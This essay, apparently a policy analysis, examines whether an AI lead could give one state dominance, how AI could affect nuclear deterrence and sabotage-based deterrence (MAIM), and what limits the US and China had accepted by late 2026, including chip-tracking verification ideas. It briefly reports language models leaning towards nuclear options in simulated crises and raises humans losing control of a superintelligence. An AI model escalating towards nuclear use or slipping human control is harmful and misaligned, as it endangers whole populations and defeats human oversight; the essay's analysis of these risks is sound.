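By December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. The actual gap may be larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The United States is also trying to widen the gap by restricting chips. Chinese companies have used advanced chips in foreign data centres, and a new American rule now requires licences for many of those arrangements. The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely.

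Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could still be decisive if AI starts to improve itself. Suppose two countries' systems improve at the same rate and one country is six months ahead. The leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The example treats capability as a single number, and nobody knows how much military strength a given ratio would provide. But it shows why a small lead in time is weak evidence against the second premise.

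AI progress appears to be speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. People still direct that research, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement. If Chinese companies get similar help from their own models, progress will speed up in both countries, and a lead of the same number of months will mean a larger gap in capability.

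A lead in AI also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, says this depends on whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A leader that needs thousands of new satellites or interceptors must spend years building them where rivals can see. Software that gets more out of intelligence the leader already collects could be ready overnight, and a rival might not notice. The second premise is therefore most plausible for cyber operations and intelligence, and least plausible for weapons that have to be built in factories.

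### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the third premise. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, point out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants. If that much wealth cannot overcome a nuclear arsenal, an economic lead from AI probably cannot either. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the country leading in AI would have to remove the rival's second-strike capability by destroying its weapons, cutting their links to commanders or shooting down the missiles it launched in retaliation.

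Suppose the rival has 300 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, which normally survive a first strike because the attacker cannot find them. An AI system finds 95 percent of the warheads, and the attacker destroys every one it finds. The remaining 15 could destroy several large cities, and the attacker cannot know beforehand that only 15 will remain. If the AI system finds each warhead independently, with the same probability, the results are as follows.

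| Chance of finding each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 15 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.97% | 0.09 | 91% |

If 300 warheads were hidden independently, raising an attacker's chance of finding each one from 50 to 95 percent would still leave it no realistic chance of finding them all. But real warheads are not independent, because a submarine carries many. If the 300 warheads were on three submarines, a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine would give an 86 percent chance of finding them all. The average number left would still be 15, but the attacker would face either no retaliation or at least 100 warheads. A country that spreads its weapons across submarines, trucks and silos avoids depending on any one hiding place.

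Strategists disagree about the value of being able to destroy only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy explains that most academics think the relative numbers hardly matter, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the technology could help the country leading in AI well before it could find every enemy weapon, because its threats in a crisis would become more believable. Even with better sensors, how much damage to accept would remain a political decision.

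The threatened state would also respond. It could build decoys, put netting over roads, move its launchers faster or feed false data to the attacker's AI. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology. It could also build more warheads. In the thought experiment, if the rival doubled its force to 600, an attacker that finds 95 percent of the warheads would leave 30, and would have to find 97.5 percent to get back to 15. Cutting off the commanders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to launch automatically if its leadership was dead.

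An attacker could not rehearse any of this. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubts that a president would risk the country by trusting a machine to have found every Chinese weapon. She and Winter-Levy conclude that deterrence should survive unless AI advances so suddenly that rivals have no time to adapt. Even then, they expect that testing new systems and changing military organisations would slow the leader down.

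Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case on the other side. He argues that the expense of attacking nuclear arsenals has protected them, and that a leader in AI could make weapons far more cheaply. For example, a defender loses the competition if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but gains the advantage if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s the leader might be able to afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors for a successful first strike.

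Missile defence makes the threatened state's position much worse. If interceptors stop 95 percent of the warheads that survive the strike, fewer than one of the original 300 gets through on average, and the chance that none does is about 47 percent. The attacker still runs a roughly even risk of losing a city, but that is far less dangerous than facing 15 warheads with no defence.

Pimpale's estimate of the savings is more doubtful. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The other 31 to 51 percent goes to production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For the tenfold reduction he has in mind, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

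He answers that much of the price of components pays for engineering and testing. A device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point about equipment that companies make in small numbers, but it is weaker for a programme of tens of thousands of interceptors, where the research cost per unit is already low and materials and factories matter more.

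The third premise is the weakest of the three at present, but states may act on the fear that it is true. A government that thinks a rival can find its missiles might build more of them, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry that such measures could lead to accidents. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and that everyone, including the winner, will be in greater danger if it fails.

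### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a great power that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a project and covertly disrupting it. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or bomb its data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter each side from a bid for dominance.

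*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that governments make the stand-off safer by agreeing on which activities would provoke an attack. The clearest candidate is the start of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously. The paper recommends that states leave their AI projects open to disruption, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the superpowers open to retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would begin as tacit restraint and might later become a written agreement with inspections.

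Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI project would work. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state would struggle to say which step justified an attack. It might not be able to see the rival's project clearly, and it could not be sure that an attack would stop the project, since engineers can rebuild data centres and move the work elsewhere. An attack would also risk war. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

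A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these doubts combine. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it and 150 in a war. Sabotage would stop the project half the time and start a war a fifth of the time. The expected loss from war is then 30. The expected benefit of sabotage is 50 multiplied by the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, so the rival should attack only if it thinks that chance is above 60 percent. If the leader protects its data centres so well that sabotage works only a quarter of the time, the expected benefit is at most 25, and the rival should not attack even if it is certain that the project would lead to domination. The example shows that the threat depends on a strong belief in the first three premises as well as on the ability to carry it out.

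Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage beforehand, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They add that threats can work without precise limits, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response and nobody has tested the threat. They blame the danger of war on the race for superintelligence, which they think would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

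The reply about retaliation is convincing. The comparison with Iran is less so, because China would be threatening a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The comparison also doesn't answer an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project because of a threat loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope the rival doesn't act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would still push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. That may be true, but it would achieve much less than preventing the race.

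*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that sabotage might slow AI but would be unlikely to halt it permanently. It also warns that if better computer security stopped cyberattacks from working, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the stand-off would become far less stable.

A state with poor visibility into a rival's AI projects might miss the advance that matters or attack a harmless project, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns. Inspections would help, but they would also show an attacker where to strike, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse monitoring for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deliberately accept that vulnerability. The superpowers did so in 1972 when they left their cities open to attack, but attacking them would have been suicidal. Data centres that a rival can disrupt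 at modest risk are more tempting targets, and leaving them open to a rival's spies may leave them open to thieves as well.

Other writers propose reducing the advantage of winning the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the race is dangerous largely because states believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to become resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough and to prepare ways to counter its new weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. If resilience worked, it would make the third premise false and remove much of the reason for sabotage. A rival might still see a reason for sabotage, though, because a country that can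 survive a breakthrough by others is also safer when it attempts one itself.

### One comparison, two opposite predictions

Even if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, nuclear history can support opposite predictions about whether great powers will limit it. Watts expects states to refuse limits on any new weapon with similar power to win wars, since the nuclear powers rejected specific rules on using theirs. By that reasoning, they will also reject rules on how they may use AI in combat or cyber operations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat nuclear history as a model of success because the superpowers later capped missile defences and warheads and destroyed a whole class of missiles. They see AI's importance as a reason to expect serious agreements.

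Both readings fit nuclear weapons, because the great powers refused one kind of limit and accepted others. They accepted caps only after the United States had lost its lead. In 1946, while the United States still expected to keep its monopoly for years, neither side had much reason to settle. If the second premise is true, AI will resemble 1946 more than 1972, when the superpowers agreed to caps. Pimpale also concludes that a leading country has no incentive to join a treaty that would benefit only the country behind it. The people most convinced that AI will give one state a lasting lead should therefore be the least hopeful about a cap, unless they expect states to agree before anyone knows who will win.

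AI poses other threats that divide the great powers less. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that capable AI will help terrorists and other small groups make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Because this would threaten all the great powers, as the spread of nuclear weapons did, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation measures alongside deterrence. They also fear that people could lose control of a superintelligence, which would threaten every state, including the one that built it. A great power could guard against both threats without giving up any advantage over its rivals that it expected to keep, except a lead it hoped to win by taking the risk.

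An agreement on AI would still be harder to enforce than nuclear agreements were. Fujimoto and Benz list three differences, which they take from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and does not need the same physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, such as the radiation readings that distinguished permitted Soviet missiles from banned ones. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI model might do.

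The second difference is overstated for frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that developing these models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, finds that computing power is the most promising place for an outsider to tell civilian from military AI, though the same chips can model the climate or plan a war. Monitoring chips could therefore serve some of the purposes that monitoring uranium serves in nuclear inspections. But each bomb needs its own nuclear material, whereas anyone with a finished model's files can copy it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than developing the original.

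## What the great powers have accepted on AI

By early December 2026, no great power had accepted a binding international limit specifically on military or frontier AI. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military actions. Russia and the United States had stopped other states from starting negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. The general law of war covers weapons that use AI, but states have not agreed on specific rules for them.

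| Date | Step | Legal force | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US–Chinese statement on nuclear decisions | None | In principle, letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | US–Chinese AI dialogue and incident channel | None | Nothing |
| 16 November 2026 | New American chip rule | Binding under American law | Chinese access to advanced chips |
| 19 November 2026 | US–Chinese understanding on military action | None, and no published text | In principle, major military action without people |
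| 21 November 2026 | Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | Sets a programme of work | Nothing yet |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain's "Manchester Compact" | A proposal | Nothing yet |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American presidency changed hands. In mid-2026 the Lima statement was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

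The statement is shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard, since neither government had announced any wish to let a machine order a nuclear strike. Both can still use AI for early warning, or to suggest options to a president who may have only minutes to choose. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

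Most of the nuclear powers were less willing to accept limits at the United Nations. In 2025, 118 states backed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. Nine states, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France but not China, voted against it, according to a United Nations record. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5.

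The United States voted against much the same principle it had accepted in Lima a year earlier. The change of government may explain the vote. Another possible reason is that the resolution presented human control as a measure to keep until states had eliminated all nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power might accept human control without accepting the goal of elimination.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

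During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

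The American side had proposed the dialogue shortly before the visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly how serious an incident would have to be to warrant using the incident channel, who would staff it, or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

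Such a channel could still be useful. War on the Rocks recounts that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring, during the American operation against Iran. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016, President Obama used it to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

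The dialogue and the channel are only confidence-building measures, and either government can easily drop them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

Trump made clear that he had conceded little. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that the United States was ahead by a year or more, and that a leading country does not open up its technology to its rival.

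### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the nuclear summit with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in the military use of AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

Bessent described the understanding in three ways, which differ a good deal in strength:

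- People should always take part in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

Suppose a general orders an offensive, and a thousand drones then choose their own targets. This would comply with a rule that a person must order any major operation, but it would break a rule that people must take part in every military decision.

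The two governments released no written statement containing the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the official news agency Xinhua, is more general and does not mention military action. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control.

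| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term the White House says both leaders agreed on | "Artificial intelligence", though China "respects" the American wording |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, and AI must stay under human control |
| 19 November 2026 | People must take part in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control |
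| The wider competition | A separate matter, in which the United States must stay ahead | A source of friction because of the chip rule |

The disagreement about names is minor, but it shows how loosely the two sides reported each other's views. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, and that China neither confirmed nor denied this.

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but without an agreed text, China could later say that it had accepted only a general principle. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding works or how anyone would monitor it.

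The understanding probably requires little of either army. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A human commander would presumably still order the command's major operations.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. The understanding would not prevent this, because an officer who approves whatever the machine suggests is still "involved".

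### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which produced the ban on blinding lasers. Any member can block a decision. In September 2026 nearly 130 states agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters of a treaty hoped a review conference in November would open negotiations.

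On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, for the convention to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. They wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

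The conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority of states backed a binding protocol by 2028, but consensus rules forced them to bargain with the states that did not want one. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

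By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night the majority gave up the promise of a protocol and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they dropped the mention of those elements, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding, but kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

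A News reports that a group of government experts now has until 2028 to develop that instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

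Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had missed an opportunity to start negotiating one. It wants them to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Nakamitsu has a point, since the mandate is the convention's first to write an instrument on these weapons. But Russia and the United States can each veto whatever the experts write.

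China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the convention's experts that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch and that could learn and evolve by themselves, which few generals would want. In 2023 China abstained on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that Russia and India opposed, as CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* shows.

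China did not vote against the October 2026 resolution either, and Løvold blames only Russia and the United States for weakening the mandate. China may have been content to let them object, since their vetoes would spare it both the treaty and the blame.

The United States has become more openly opposed. It did not vote against the 2023 resolution or abstain on it, but it voted against the 2026 one. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, which is more demanding than the 2023 request for a report, so American policy may have changed less than the votes suggest.

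Løvold concludes that states that want legal rules on these weapons will have to pursue them elsewhere. The likely result is a treaty like those on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Denying chips to China

The toughest American legal measure against the spread of advanced AI restricts a rival's access to it. The United States requires licences for sales of advanced chips to China, and the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it.

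The controls resemble nonproliferation in method, since they deny a rival something it needs, much as nuclear suppliers withhold enrichment technology. But China has not agreed to them, so they are not arms control as defined here. China also gets nothing in return, unlike the members of the NPT, and no other great power is helping to enforce the controls.

The controls could help or hinder a later agreement. The United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on Chinese AI, as it gave up Pacific fortifications for limits on Japanese battleships. But Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the American offer will lose much of its value, and outsiders will find it harder to count China's chips.

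### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that goes further than the American and Chinese understandings. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Burnham plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

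The independent checks would be the most important addition, because neither the United States nor China has agreed to let anyone verify that it is keeping its promises to the other. They are also the part Washington is most likely to resist. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He has also said that he and Xi both want moderate regulation for safety, so a general promise of human oversight may be possible.

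Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will therefore ask others for commitments it has not yet put into its own law.

### Could anyone check a limit?

A rule that a person must approve each attack would be harder to monitor than the ban on using gas. A drone strike looks the same to its victims whether or not a person approved it, and an army can add or remove the approval step by changing the drone's software.

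Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial remedy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would record what their operators saw and decided, and would submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. If someone later questioned an attack, investigators could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the record. The records would reveal tactics, though, and an army could keep some of its weapons outside the system.

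A limit on the development of frontier AI would be easier to check, because developers need large numbers of specialised chips and only a few factories make the best ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme in which governments would track chips from the factory onwards. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was helping to train, and the developer would keep enough information to prove to inspectors which training run had produced that snapshot. The scheme is designed to keep the model confidential.

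Inspectors would need to check few chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips, and a forbidden training run would need 20,000 of them, or 2 percent. If the inspectors choose 100 chips at random, they have about an 87 percent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. With 228 chips, the chance rises to 99 percent.

The calculation fails if the country runs the forbidden project on undeclared chips. A 2 percent error in the count would be enough to hide all 20,000. Smuggling makes such errors more likely, and so would a Chinese chip industry that foreign inspectors had not watched from the start.

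Better training methods would also weaken the limit over time. If developers needed half as many chips each year to reach the same capability, the forbidden run would take only 2,500 chips after three years. Inspectors would then have to check about 1,840 chips to have the same 99 percent chance of catching it. Governments could lower the permitted scale of training each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities. Inspecting training also comes too late if someone has already finished a dangerous model.

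China and the United States would also each have reason to distrust monitoring software on the other's chips. Inspections could help a state plan sabotage, because Shavit's confidential snapshots protect information about the model but not about the building.

Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI, is moderately optimistic. He thinks preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Governments would have to build an incomplete system early so that they could close its gaps once they wanted a treaty. This is a reasonable programme for limits on training, but it would not help with the November understanding on military action, because inspectors could not tell from a data centre's records whether an officer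 approved a strike.

### Lead, uncertainty or verification?

If disruptive weapons resist regulation in the way Watts describes, we would expect the strongest state to seek limits on AI and its challengers to refuse them. The United States is the strongest military power and the leader in AI, and it has rejected any limit that would slow it down. Its position is closer to its own in 1946, when it led in atomic weapons, than to Britain's on the submarine.

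In Geneva, many weaker states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons and the strongest state opposed it, almost the reverse of the alignment over submarines. The weaker states may expect the great powers to build better autonomous weapons than they can, or they may want a treaty for humanitarian reasons.

Russia fits Watts's argument better. It lags far behind the United States and China in frontier AI and is fighting a war in which drones are very important, so it has much to lose from a treaty on autonomous weapons. But as with landmines, the weapons' usefulness could explain Russia's refusal of such a treaty even if Russia doesn't hope to rise in the ranking.

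According to War on the Rocks, great powers are likely to resist constraints on AI because they are unsure of its future military value. Watts used similar reasoning in 2016 to predict that states would not soon ban autonomous weapons. His prediction has held up, but uncertainty does not convincingly explain American policy. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports, and Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. Neither man sounded unsure that AI was worth having, though either may have had private doubts.

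Uncertainty doesn't have to prevent a limit either. A government worried mainly about giving up something of unknown value could propose a short ban, like the five-year one on bombing from balloons. Trump instead objected to slowing down at all because, he said, his country was winning.

Weak verification is a better explanation, but the evidence for it so far is mostly indirect. The United States and China have chosen measures that need no inspection, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's view that AI falls into a "dead zone" for agreements. But a government that did not want to give anything up would choose the same measures. In Geneva the argument was about whether to negotiate at all, and the objections Løvold records were to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" rather than to inspections.

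The American wish to stay ahead therefore explains the lack of a cap on frontier AI better than uncertainty or weak verification does. It also makes verification harder. Trump's remark that a leader does not open up its technology was about keeping the lead, but it would also rule out most inspections, because the leader has more to lose from letting a rival examine its technology. If the United States did want a cap, it would still have to deal with hidden chips and untrusted hardware.

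The limits on AI that the United States and China have accepted address dangers they share, such as an accidental war or a machine launching nuclear weapons. Neither country has to give up any of its military position to guard against these dangers. The great powers likewise kept their own arsenals when they cooperated on nonproliferation.

The absence of limits on AI may not be permanent. The 1963 hotline restricted no missiles, but in 1972 the superpowers capped their missile launchers, once the American lead had gone and satellites could count them. Neither condition yet holds for AI. The United States still expects to stay ahead, and nobody has built a system for checking compliance with a limit on frontier models.
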